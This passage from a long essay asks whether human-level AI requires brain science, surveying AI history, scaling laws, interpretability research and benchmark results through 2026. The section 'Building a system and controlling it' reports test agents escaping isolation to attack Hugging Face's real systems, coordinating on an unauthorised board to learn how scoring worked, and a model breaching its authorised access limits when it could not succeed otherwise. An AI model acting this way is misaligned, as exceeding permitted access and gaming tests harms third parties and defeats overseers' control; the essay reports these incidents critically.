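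### Nielsen's measure of how far AI had to go

Nielsen adapted Conway's law to judge AI's progress. In a chapter of his 2015 textbook, available online as Engineering LibreTexts' *On the future of neural networks*, he points out that the law does not apply directly to AI because nobody knows the parts of an intelligent machine. Boeing, by contrast, can hire the right experts because it knows what an aircraft consists of. Nielsen therefore looks for a version of the law that fits a science.

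Nielsen took medicine as his example. Galen and Hippocrates studied the whole body. As researchers discovered deep ideas, such as the germ theory of disease, there were eventually too many for one person to master, and the field split into specialisms that formed around them. A field's social structure is therefore a rough guide to how many deep ideas it has. By this measure, deep learning was "still a rather shallow field". It had a few main conferences, many papers used the same method of adjusting weights to reduce a measure of error, and one person could still master most of its deepest ideas. Nielsen thought general AI would take a great many deep ideas, so he put it "several decades (at least)" away.

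He assumes that the more complicated a mind is, the more ideas its builders must have. That isn't necessarily true if the machine learns.

### Learning the whole task

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, rejects that assumption. He writes that over 70 years of AI research, researchers kept building their own knowledge into programs. This always helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and more general methods that used far more computing power eventually overtook these programs. He argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity.

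His examples include chess, where the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, and Go, where search and learning from self-play succeeded about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed methods based on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract in the 1970s, and neural networks have since relied even less on such knowledge. The table shows how much the division of labour inside such programs changed.

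| Task | Typical parts that people designed or trained separately | What replaced them |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | Detectors for edges and other local features, a way of summarising them, a classifier | A network trained to go from pixels to labels |
| Translating | Matching of words across languages, a table of phrases, a model of word order, a model of fluent text | A network trained to go from sentence to sentence |
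| Recognising speech | A model of speech sounds, a pronouncing dictionary, a model of likely word sequences | A network trained to go from sound to text |

The gains were large. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a neural network's five guesses missed the right label for about 15 per cent of photographs, compared with 26 per cent for the best rival entry. Google reported that replacing its phrase-based translator in 2016 cut errors on simple sentences by an average of 60 per cent.

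Sutton's account simplifies the history. The 1997 chess program also used a detailed method of scoring positions, which its designers tuned with help from grandmasters. The designers of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, divided it into a network that suggested moves, another that judged positions, and a search procedure they wrote to connect the two. They also gave the networks hand-designed information about Go, such as how many empty points lie next to each group of stones. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, did without that information, used one network instead of two, and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

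Fodor's difficulty has turned out similarly. Most language models use a mechanism called attention, which calculates how much each piece of a text should affect the pieces that follow. In principle, anything in the text can bear on anything later in it, much as Fodor said of beliefs. A text of 1,000 pieces has about 500,000 pairs, and one of 10,000 pieces has about 50 million, which computers can handle. Training determines what the network treats as relevant. Current models routinely rule out a recipe because of a guest's allergy mentioned pages earlier, though they also fail to use some relevant details. Nobody has given the general account of relevance that Fodor thought was lacking, but engineers have made a lot of progress without it.

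That makes Nielsen's inference look weaker than it did in 2015. The several decades he allowed have not passed, so his forecast could still come true. But single networks now write software, translate and answer questions about pictures, and their developers still train them mainly with the method he thought was not enough on its own. The field has also split into more specialisms since then, as he expected of a maturing science, so a defender could say that the deep ideas did arrive. It is hard to tell how much of the progress came from new ideas and how much from more computing power. Engineering LibreTexts also includes two of his predictions that have held up better: that deep learning was here to stay, and that profits from machine learning might matter more than any single breakthrough. He called his argument about dates tentative and said it was too early to tell.

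### One general learner or many evolved modules

If a network can learn such different skills by one method, perhaps the brain does too. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this view with the one Leda Cosmides and John Tooby popularised in evolutionary psychology. They see the mind as a large collection of evolved programs, each for a particular problem such as recognising faces, choosing a mate or watching for predators. In the universal learning view, the brain starts with machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and learns everything else.

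The regions of the cortex lie in much the same places in everyone. Evolved modules could explain this, but so could a general learner, if similar signals arrive at the same places in each brain. Reading is a good test, because writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have built a module for it. Yet in most people who can read, a patch of cortex in roughly the same position responds strongly to written words.

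The essay also describes cases in which the cortex takes on unfamiliar work. Some blind people navigate by the echoes of their tongue clicks, which brain scans show they process largely in regions that sighted people use for vision. Others have learned to see in a primitive way with a device that stimulates the tongue with patterns of weak electric current. Together with the rerouted ferrets, these cases make it hard to believe that evolution fixed each region's job in detail. But evolution could still have supplied more than an ability to learn, and Zador's newborn colts and burrowing mice are evidence that it did.

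Even the essay's universal learner has parts. The essay compares the hippocampus to a database, the basal ganglia to a central processor, and the amygdala and related regions to a system that works out what is valuable. This divides the brain by what each part contributes to learning, while Cosmides and Tooby divide it by subject. Someone can reject one division and accept another, as with Parnas's two versions of one program. A builder who follows the essay needs a memory, a source of reward and a way to route information, which is far fewer parts than one module for every problem our ancestors faced.

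### Parts inside and around the networks

Developers have meanwhile been putting parts back into AI systems. The simplest case is a language model that uses tools, such as Kurshan's example of GPT-4 working with Wolfram Alpha, a program that does mathematics. The model only sends a question and gets an answer back, so neither program's developers need to know how the other works. But people can specify arithmetic exactly. The network still has to decide when a problem calls for arithmetic, and that decision is much closer to what Fodor meant by general thought.

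Many large models also contain parts, in an arrangement called a mixture of experts. Some layers of the network hold many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each piece of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them, or 5.5 per cent, at a time. Researchers at the French company Mistral looked for experts that specialized by topic in an earlier model and found no obvious pattern. The router's choices seemed to depend more on grammar and the form of the text. Developers choose the number of experts, but training determines what each one does. The experts and the router learn together, so no team could have built one expert separately from a description of its interface.

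Systems of several agents are a better test of whether intellectual work can be divided, because each agent is a complete model with its own share of the task. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent directing several others did 90 per cent better than a single agent on the company's own test of research questions. But such systems used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, so part of the gain may have come from extra computing rather than from dividing the work.

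In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim and colleagues controlled for this by giving single agents and teams comparable computing budgets across 180 set-ups. On a financial task that split into independent questions, a team with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the steps before it, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than one agent. How well intellectual work divides therefore depends on the task, even when identical workers do it, as Simon's idea of near-decomposability would lead one to expect.

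None of these systems shows that a mind must divide into parts that people could design separately. Their central networks learned general skills without anyone first listing the parts of thought, and they may or may not have formed such parts during training. Developers divided the project into jobs such as chips, data, training and testing. They could do this because none of those jobs requires a theory of how the finished network divides its work.

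## How today's AI systems were built, and how much of them anyone understands

If human-level AI has to wait for brain science, the best systems so far should depend on discoveries about the brain and have improved when neuroscientists made new ones. Today's systems are not yet human-level, but they do enough intellectual work that their history is the best available test of this idea.

### What AI took from brain science

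AI researchers took a good deal from neuroscience, starting with the artificial neuron. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a nerve cell as a logic device that either fires or doesn't. Suppose a cell has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and fires when their sum reaches a threshold. It fires only when both inputs are 1 if the threshold is 2, but either input is enough if the threshold is 1. A network of such cells can carry out simple logical calculations.

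Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* quotes the science historian Matthew Cobb, who calls this framework "complete rubbish" because real nervous systems are not wired that way. If he is right, the earliest idea AI took from neuroscience was mistaken. It was still useful to engineers, who needed a unit that could calculate, whether or not it resembled a cell.

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that connections in the brain strengthen with use. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a learning machine publicised in 1958, also learned by changing its connections, but it used a different rule, changing them according to whether its last prediction had been right. At about the same time, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to simple features such as lines, and that later cells respond to more complex ones. Convolutional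 networks use a simplified version of this arrangement. Their early layers apply the same small edge detector at every position in a picture, and later layers combine the results into shapes such as ears or faces. A convolutional network won the 2012 ImageNet contest.

With reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, ideas moved in both directions. Psychologists had long studied how animals learn from rewards, and in the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto turned some of this into mathematics. Their program predicts how much reward is coming and corrects itself by the error in that prediction:

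error = reward received + value predicted now − value predicted a moment ago

Suppose a monkey gets juice worth 1 after a light comes on. At first the monkey doesn't expect the juice, so the juice produces an error of 1. Once the monkey has learned that the light means juice, the juice produces no error, and leaving it out produces an error of −1. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that dopamine neurons in monkeys fired in this pattern, including a drop in firing when expected juice did not arrive. Computer scientists had the formula before neuroscientists recognised it in the brain.

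Other essential methods owe much less to neuroscience. Backpropagation, the usual way to work out how to adjust each weight, wasn't directly based on it. In a network with an input of 1 and two weights in a row, 2 and 3, the output is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is 1. Calculus shows that this error rises at a rate of 6 as the first weight increases and at a rate of 4 as the second does. Reducing the weights in those proportions, by 0.06 and 0.04, brings the output down to about 5.74. But calculating the rate for the first weight requires the value of the second. No one knows how information about a synapse's strength could reach another synapse earlier in the chain, which is one reason neuroscientists doubt that brains use this method.

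The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, came from machine translation. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) dropped the part of earlier translation systems that processed a sentence one word at a time and relied on attention instead, so that chips could work on all the words at once. "Attention" is a term from psychology, but the mechanism consists of multiplying lists of numbers. Vaswani and colleagues defended it with translation scores and training times.

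The idea of predicting text predates today's AI systems. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon measured how well people can guess the next letter of an English passage, without needing to know how their brains made the guesses. He wanted to know how far messages could be compressed.

We can't know how AI would have developed without neuroscience, and perhaps no one would have tried networks of simple units without the brain as an example. But engineers took most of these ideas from the brain science of the 1940s to 1960s, long before anyone had mapped even a worm's nervous system. They used the ideas as hints and found out by trial and error which ones worked. Neuroscientists now use artificial networks to study the brain. Quanta Magazine quotes one of them, Jenelle Feather, as saying that these networks resemble parts of the brain more closely than any earlier models did.

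### The making of one language model

Leading AI companies publish little about how they train their strongest models. In November 2026, a newer company, Reflection AI, published an unusually full account of its first model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, Abdulhamid and colleagues, 2026). Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion weights, of which it uses about 23 billion at a time.

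Like other language models, Beam handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it assigns a probability to each of about 152,000 possible next tokens. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

| Job | What Reflection's staff did | How they could tell whether it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Reduced 245 billion web pages to 97 billion by removing exact copies, then filtered mathematics, code and science separately | Trained small models on different mixtures and compared their errors |
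| Architecture | Chose 52 layers, most of them with 256 experts, of which 8 work on each token | Tried each change on small models first |
| Chips and networking | Linked 6,144 Nvidia processors and kept the heaviest traffic inside each rack | Measured how much of the time went into training that they kept |
| Pre-training | Trained the network to predict 23.8 trillion tokens of text | Compared its error with a forecast from smaller models |
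| Later training | Had the model attempt tasks more than 100 million times, using about 10,500 processors | Checked many answers automatically, for example by running a program's tests |
| Evaluation | Tested abilities and safety, partly through outside firms | Used some private problems that were not in the training data |

These jobs can all be done without an explanation of thought, but they require a great deal of knowledge about data, chips and training. For example, standard filters for web text would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of the technical material that Reflection wanted to keep. Someone had to notice this and design other filters.

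Reflection's staff chose much of the architecture by experiment. They built a series of models of increasing size and tried each proposed change on the smaller ones. They accepted a change if it reliably saved computing power at several sizes without making training unstable or hurting performance on other tests. They often had reasons to expect a change to help, but they judged it by the results. This is close to Turing's plan of trying one learning machine, then another, and comparing them.

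The jobs depended on each other more than the table suggests. Earlier versions of Beam used attention units of size 256, until the staff found that a piece of software for their new chips handled that size incorrectly. They switched to 128, which more software supported, and saw no loss of quality. In another case, a routine that kept numbers within a normal range took up so much of each chip that it delayed communication between chips. The routine did its own job correctly, so someone had to look at how it affected communication to find the problem. Replacing it made each training step 10 per cent faster.

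Pre-training took 21.9 days, 1.7 of which went to other uses of the machines. Training stopped and recovered 103 times, or about once every five hours. A typical restart took roughly an hour, including the return to full speed. Over the whole run, 77.0 per cent of the time went into training that Reflection kept. After a planned relaunch with accumulated fixes, the figure rose to 92.3 per cent for the last fifth of the steps. Two people were always on call and recorded every failure in a shared logbook so the next shift could look up earlier repairs.

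Some failures appear only when the whole system runs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes how staff from five organisations trained Solar Open, a Korean model, on 504 processors. Tests on two to four machines did not reveal a storage bottleneck that appeared with about 60. Engineers monitoring only their own part of the system could not have found its cause.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists its contributors alphabetically, so it does not show who did what. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, lists people by team, including teams for pre-training, later training, evaluation and running the finished models. At least four people worked in three of the teams. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) divides the training work into five jobs and lists the same four people under each. The last two lists suggest that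 some people work on several parts of the process, as one would expect if someone must understand how the parts fit together, though they do not show how much each person knew.

Later training shows how hard it is to add an ability as a separate part. Reflection trained one copy of the model mainly on tasks such as programming and another on safe behaviour. It then trained a single model to match the probabilities that these two "teachers" gave to each token. In the safety teacher's last stage of training, its refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3 per cent and its willingness to answer harmless ones fell by 10.5 per cent. Merging the teachers restored most of the lost willingness to answer harmless requests, but it also undid about half of the increase in refusals of harmful ones. Engineers can usually combine two programs and keep the functions of both, but Reflection had to test the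 merged model to find out how much of each teacher's behaviour remained.

### Predicting the error without a theory of thought

A large training run is too expensive to repeat until it works, so developers need to know beforehand whether it is worth doing. They use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the errors of smaller models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used this one:

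L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the model's average error on text it has not seen. For each token, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a confident correct prediction scores close to zero. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Fitting the formula to hundreds of training runs gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, and the exponents a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, these values give the following errors.

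| Term | What it stands for | Value |
|---|---|---|
| E | Error that remains however large the model and its training data, because several continuations of a text may be reasonable | 1.69 |
| A/Nᵃ | Extra error because the network has a limited number of weights | 0.08 |
| B/Dᵇ | Extra error because it trained on a limited amount of text | 0.16 |
| L | Total | About 1.94 |

An error of 1.94 is equivalent to choosing evenly among about seven possible tokens, because e^1.94 is about 7. With unlimited weights and data, the number of tokens would fall to about 5.4. Doubling the data would reduce the error by about 0.03, and doubling the weights by a little under 0.02, so this model would gain more from extra data than from extra weights. The constants are estimates, and researchers at Epoch AI later refitted some of the data and put E at about 1.82.

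Reflection used a simpler formula, L = aCᵇ + c, where C is the computing used in training, b is negative, and c is the error that remains with unlimited computing. The simpler formula makes sense because Reflection kept the number of tokens per active weight constant on its ladder. Computing is roughly proportional to N × D, so if N and D grow in proportion, each grows roughly as the square root of C. Both shrinking terms in the longer formula then become powers of C, and one power can approximate their sum.

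Reflection also used the formula to compare designs. If a small model with a new feature reached a certain error using 10 units of computing, and by the formula the old design would have needed 11, the feature had a compute efficiency of 1.1. Reflection treated differences of less than 5 per cent as noise. The full model's error matched the company's prediction, on a curve that covered a 10,000-fold range of computing. This is the company's own account, and it measured the error on its own collections of text and code. But it shows that builders can forecast an important property of a network, its error, without knowing how the network will work inside.

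The formula does not predict whether a model will be able to prove a theorem or plan an experiment. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives a small example. As its models got better at predicting text in general, their error in predicting the text of several standard tests tended to fall too. But on all but one of those tests, even models with a billion active weights chose the right answer barely more often than chance. A model can raise the probability it gives to the right answer among four from 10 to 24 per cent and still choose wrongly every time, because at least one wrong answer remains more probable.

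Tasks with many steps can hide progress in a similar way. If a model gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, it completes a ten-step task about 11 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it completes the task about 90 per cent of the time. Someone who looked only at completed tasks would see the ability appear suddenly, although the model had improved gradually at each step. Nobody has a reliable formula relating a model's error on text to how well it can do the work people do, so even an accurate scaling law cannot give a date for human-level AI.

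### What researchers have found inside

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that outsiders are right to be alarmed that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". His co-founder Chris Olah likes to describe such systems as "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training method, but how the network works emerges during training. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, similarly admitting that his company had "certainly" not solved the problem of understanding its models.

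Amodei calls this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, which seems too strong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and his own footnote compares AI systems to plants and economies, which people also influence without understanding them in detail. But the ignorance is more surprising with AI systems, because people made them from scratch and can examine them completely.

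Researchers have learned some things by examining the inside of these networks. A single unit usually takes part in many unrelated concepts, so its activity is hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers trained a second network to re-describe the activity of many units as a few entries from a very long list. Many of these entries, which they call features, correspond to recognisable ideas, such as "genres of music that express discontent". They found more than 30 million features in one model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

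Researchers can also trace how features affect one another. In one example, Claude has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates the feature for Texas, which combines with the feature for "capital" to produce "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, tested this by replacing the activity for Texas with the activity for California. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that it was using the state to find the capital.

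The same study looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of features computed the approximate sum, while another computed its last digit. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. It had apparently learned to add and to explain addition from different kinds of examples. The researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

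Anthropic announced a broader result on 6 July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is about the list of numbers that a model passes from layer to layer. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change to this list would affect the model's chance of using a particular word, either immediately or later, and averaged the effects over a thousand texts. If changing the list in a certain direction tends to make the model use the word "France", whatever the text is about, that direction is a good candidate for the model's internal representation of France.

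They then read and altered these representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its representation of Spanish with the one for French, it identified the passage as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but still continued the passage in Spanish. The model therefore relied on the representation to answer questions about the language, but not for the more routine task of continuing the text. When the researchers suppressed the most active representations of this kind, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with tasks that needed flexible reasoning.

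This resembles the global workspace that Baars proposed for the mind. Stanley Franklin had tried to build one, but nobody designed this one, and the training did not explicitly encourage it. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the theory for the brain, were struck by this in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They also note that activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself by circulating between regions, which is largely absent from the model. They think that brains probably have cells specialised for the workspace, whereas the model uses the same units for everything.

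Anthropic studied its own model, so independent checks matter. Neel Nanda, who leads similar research at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main findings on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, but he is not convinced of every detail in the paper and has no strong view on whether this memory is really like the brain's workspace. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the website Hugging Face, adds that there had already been many claims to read the minds of language models.

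Brain science helped here by suggesting what to look for, though the model already had its workspace, if that is the right word, before anyone looked. Jonas and Kording found that complete recordings of a chip were not enough to explain it without good ideas about what it might be doing, and the same seems true of neural networks. Researchers can record and change every number in a network, but they have explained only a small part of what it does.

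### What the systems could do by late 2026

Despite this ignorance, the systems improved quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best model scored about 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. On the same day, the model scored 99.9 per cent when the foundation used other software, including features designed by OpenAI, to manage the model's memory of the game.

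In July 2025, the best AI score on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 per cent. The two scores are not quite comparable, because Epoch AI had corrected the problems in the meantime and reduced their number from 50 to 43.

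METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. It estimated 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks, and a correction in March 2026 had already cut some recent estimates by up to 20 per cent. Most employers also expect a success rate well above 50 per cent.

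AI now writes much of the code at the companies that build it. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is the company's own count, and writing code is only part of the work, since someone also has to decide what to build and check that it works.

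| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | About 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath, hardest level | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| Task length at which a model succeeds half the time | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Share of Anthropic's new code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |

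These scores do not amount to human-level AI. Most of the tests have answers that a computer can check, and developers train models heavily on tasks of that kind, so the scores may overstate how well models do other work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. When the security firm Irregular tested Beam's hacking skill, the model completed 43 to 60 per cent of separate tasks, depending on their type, but no full operations.

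Some neuroscientists object more strongly. Cobb says that these systems "do not understand anything". He may be right that a maggot knows things about its surroundings in a way that no computer does, but human-level AI, as defined here, depends on what a system can do. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who studies neural circuits, thinks adding biological detail would help a great deal, and says today's systems have "no way to reason" as a brain does. He is probably right if he means that they don't reason the way people do, but the mathematics results and the experiment with Dallas are evidence that they can work through a new problem in steps.

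AI developers have therefore made a lot of progress without the explanation of the brain that they supposedly needed. This progress rules out any version of the brain-first argument that implies today's systems are impossible, but it doesn't show that the same methods will produce the abilities still missing.

### Building a system and controlling it

People can build a machine without being able to predict what it will do in a new situation, and even if they can predict what it will do, they may not be able to control it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of AI agents when some of them broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk (2026), in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about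 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

OpenAI had built agents that were good at hacking, the skill the test was meant to measure, but it had not foreseen how they would use it. Behaviour is hard to predict in smaller tests too. The security firm Gray Swan gave Beam a hacking exercise with limits on which systems it could enter. Beam stayed within the limits in all five attempts when it could succeed that way, but broke them in four of five when it could not. Five attempts are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that good behaviour on one version of a task does not guarantee good behaviour on another.

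Amodei argues that developers cannot rule out such behaviour because they do not understand what produces it. He hopes that by 2027 researchers will be able to detect most problems by examining a model's internal workings. Testing and restrictions on what agents can access may also help, since a bank can control what its staff do without understanding their brains.

Poor control can still affect when human-level AI arrives. After the attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, the company shelved the release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Delays could be longer if governments or companies decide they need to understand these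 systems before going further. They would then be waiting for a better understanding of artificial networks, and a complete account of the human brain might contribute little to that.

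## Whether the remaining gaps call for brain science or a theory of intelligence

Someone can accept that AI got this far without an explanation of the brain and still think that it will need one to gain the abilities it lacks. The missing abilities that sceptics name most often are data efficiency, learning that continues after training, and physical skill.

Even if neuroscience could supply these abilities, human-level AI would have to wait for it only if neuroscience were necessary for developing them. Suppose chemists know that a certain plant relieves pain. Studying the plant is necessary if they could not find a painkiller any other way. If studying it would only save them ten years, it is helpful but not necessary. If moulds and random screening produce painkillers about as often, the plant is one source of ideas among several.

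### Words heard and tokens read

Children learn to talk from very little language. According to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026), they hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by age three. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses an estimate of 100 million words by age 13, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses an estimate of 350 million by college age.

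| Learner | Language taken in |
|---|---|
| Child by age 3 | At most 30 to 40 million words |
| Child by age 13 | About 100 million words |
| Student of college age | About 350 million words |
| Pythia-410m, a small language model | About 230 billion words (300 billion tokens) |
| Beam | 23.8 trillion tokens |

At 1.3 tokens a word, Beam was trained on about 180,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard. But Beam also has skills in law, chemistry and programming that few 13-year-olds have, so a fair comparison has to hold the skill constant. *Reading Without a Reader* does this for grammar, using a test in which the model has to pick the grammatical sentence in each pair. Pythia-410m got 80.5 per cent right after training on 230 billion words. Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on no more than 100 million words, have scored higher on the same test, so grammar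 alone does not require a huge amount of text.

Meaning seems harder to learn than grammar. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of what children aged 6 to 36 months heard. With more data, their grammar improved acceptably, but their grasp of meaning and knowledge of the world improved less than those of models trained on synthetic text. The transcripts cover only part of what the children heard. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), which draws on the same recordings, had only 4.67 million words from all the children combined. The models also learned from text alone, without seeing the objects that the words refer to.

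Frank also found that children get better at learning words as they grow, whereas the small language models he trained did not. He used parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, a child's odds of saying a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power, κ. If κ is 1, every hour of listening counts equally, and if κ is higher, later hours count more. The children's average κ was between 10.6 and 13.3, depending on the sample. If a child has an even chance of saying a word at 20 months, the chance at 22 months is 52 per cent with a κ of 1 and 73 per cent with a κ of 10.6. The language models learned from up to 24 million words of speech to children, and their κ stayed around 1.

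Some of this acceleration may come from children getting better at talking, since parents reported the words their children said, not the words they understood. Frank suggests that children learn faster as their memory and processing speed mature, and as they use words they know to work out new ones. Either idea might help someone design a learning program. Frank found the acceleration with questionnaires, without examining neurons, so research on how people learn can inform AI even while brain cells remain poorly understood.

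### The case that the gap is smaller than it looks

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, lists possible reasons why children need less data than language models, including the concepts they already have, the sights and sounds that accompany words, and conversation with other people. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, argues that most of the gap comes from factors like these and from choices developers made for reasons other than sample efficiency.

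People bring years of earlier learning to a new task. The essay cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who redrew a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise ladders, monsters and other objects. People took over 20 minutes to finish the redrawn game, compared with under 2 for the original. A network that starts from random weights is in roughly the same position with every game.

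Children also take in far more than words. Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks, estimated how much in 2024. By his figures, extended to the age of 12, a child gets about 170 times as many bits through the eyes as a language model gets from text. The essay corrects several of his assumptions, including that a fibre of the optic nerve carries 10 bytes a second. Measurements in guinea pigs suggest about 10 bits. On the corrected figures, the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over 12 years. A collection of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the child gets about 15 times as much.

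In the discussion under the essay, Byrnes objects that people born blind are about as capable as anyone else. He thinks, from memory, that vision supplies over 99 per cent of the brain's sensory data. If so, a blind child's other senses would still supply about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits, a seventh of what the text collection holds, which is a gap far smaller than 180,000-fold. But counting bits may be the wrong approach. *LLM catapult*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, calls the raw sensory bitrate meaningless. A child who looks out of the same window for an hour receives about 40 billion bits by this count and may learn almost nothing.

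The brain's size may also help it learn from less data, since larger networks need less data to reach the same error. It has about 150 trillion synapses, roughly 15 times the rumoured number of weights in Claude Mythos. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The Sample Efficiency Black Hole* (2026) that even an infinitely large network would still need about a tenth as much data.

The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues confirms this. When developers divide their computing optimally between weights and data, the extra error from limited weights is about 0.82 times the extra error from limited data. An infinitely large network would have no error from limited weights, so it could reach the same total with 1.82 times as much error from limited data. That error is proportional to 1/D^0.28, where D is the amount of data, so D could fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Nobody has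 tested the formula on networks of such sizes, but if it holds, making present networks bigger would close very little of the gap.

Developers have also had little reason to use less text while it was plentiful. The LessWrong essay reports that training on the same text four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on 160 million tokens of non-language patterns made by simple random rules. The network then learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. These gains are useful but small compared with a gap of thousands of times.

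Patel's better argument is about skills that a model learns after its general training. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples for a single skill, and a model may make thousands of attempts at one practice problem. What people learn in childhood can't explain this difference, because the model has already read more than any person could.

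Having experts write a model's examples also complicates Sutton's lesson that general methods beat human knowledge. Rogers (2026) separates a strong reading of the lesson, that scale is all anyone needs, from a weaker one, that methods relying on computation have beaten methods relying on human knowledge. Rogers then asks whose knowledge it is, since lawyers and accountants who write examples put their own knowledge into the model through the data.

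### Whether a builder needs to close it

A machine that can do the work counts as human-level AI, however much training data it needed. The LessWrong essay and Patel agree that an inefficient learner can be very useful, because a company can train it once and then run many copies.

Suppose teaching a model a task costs $10 million in examples and computing. That is $100 per job if 100,000 people do the task for a living, but $500,000 per job if only 20 do. Some intellectual work also has almost no examples to learn from, such as research in a field that began last year. Data efficiency therefore passes the necessity part of Kokotajlo's test for some work but not for most of it. The remaining question is whether AI developers will learn to improve it without studying the brain.

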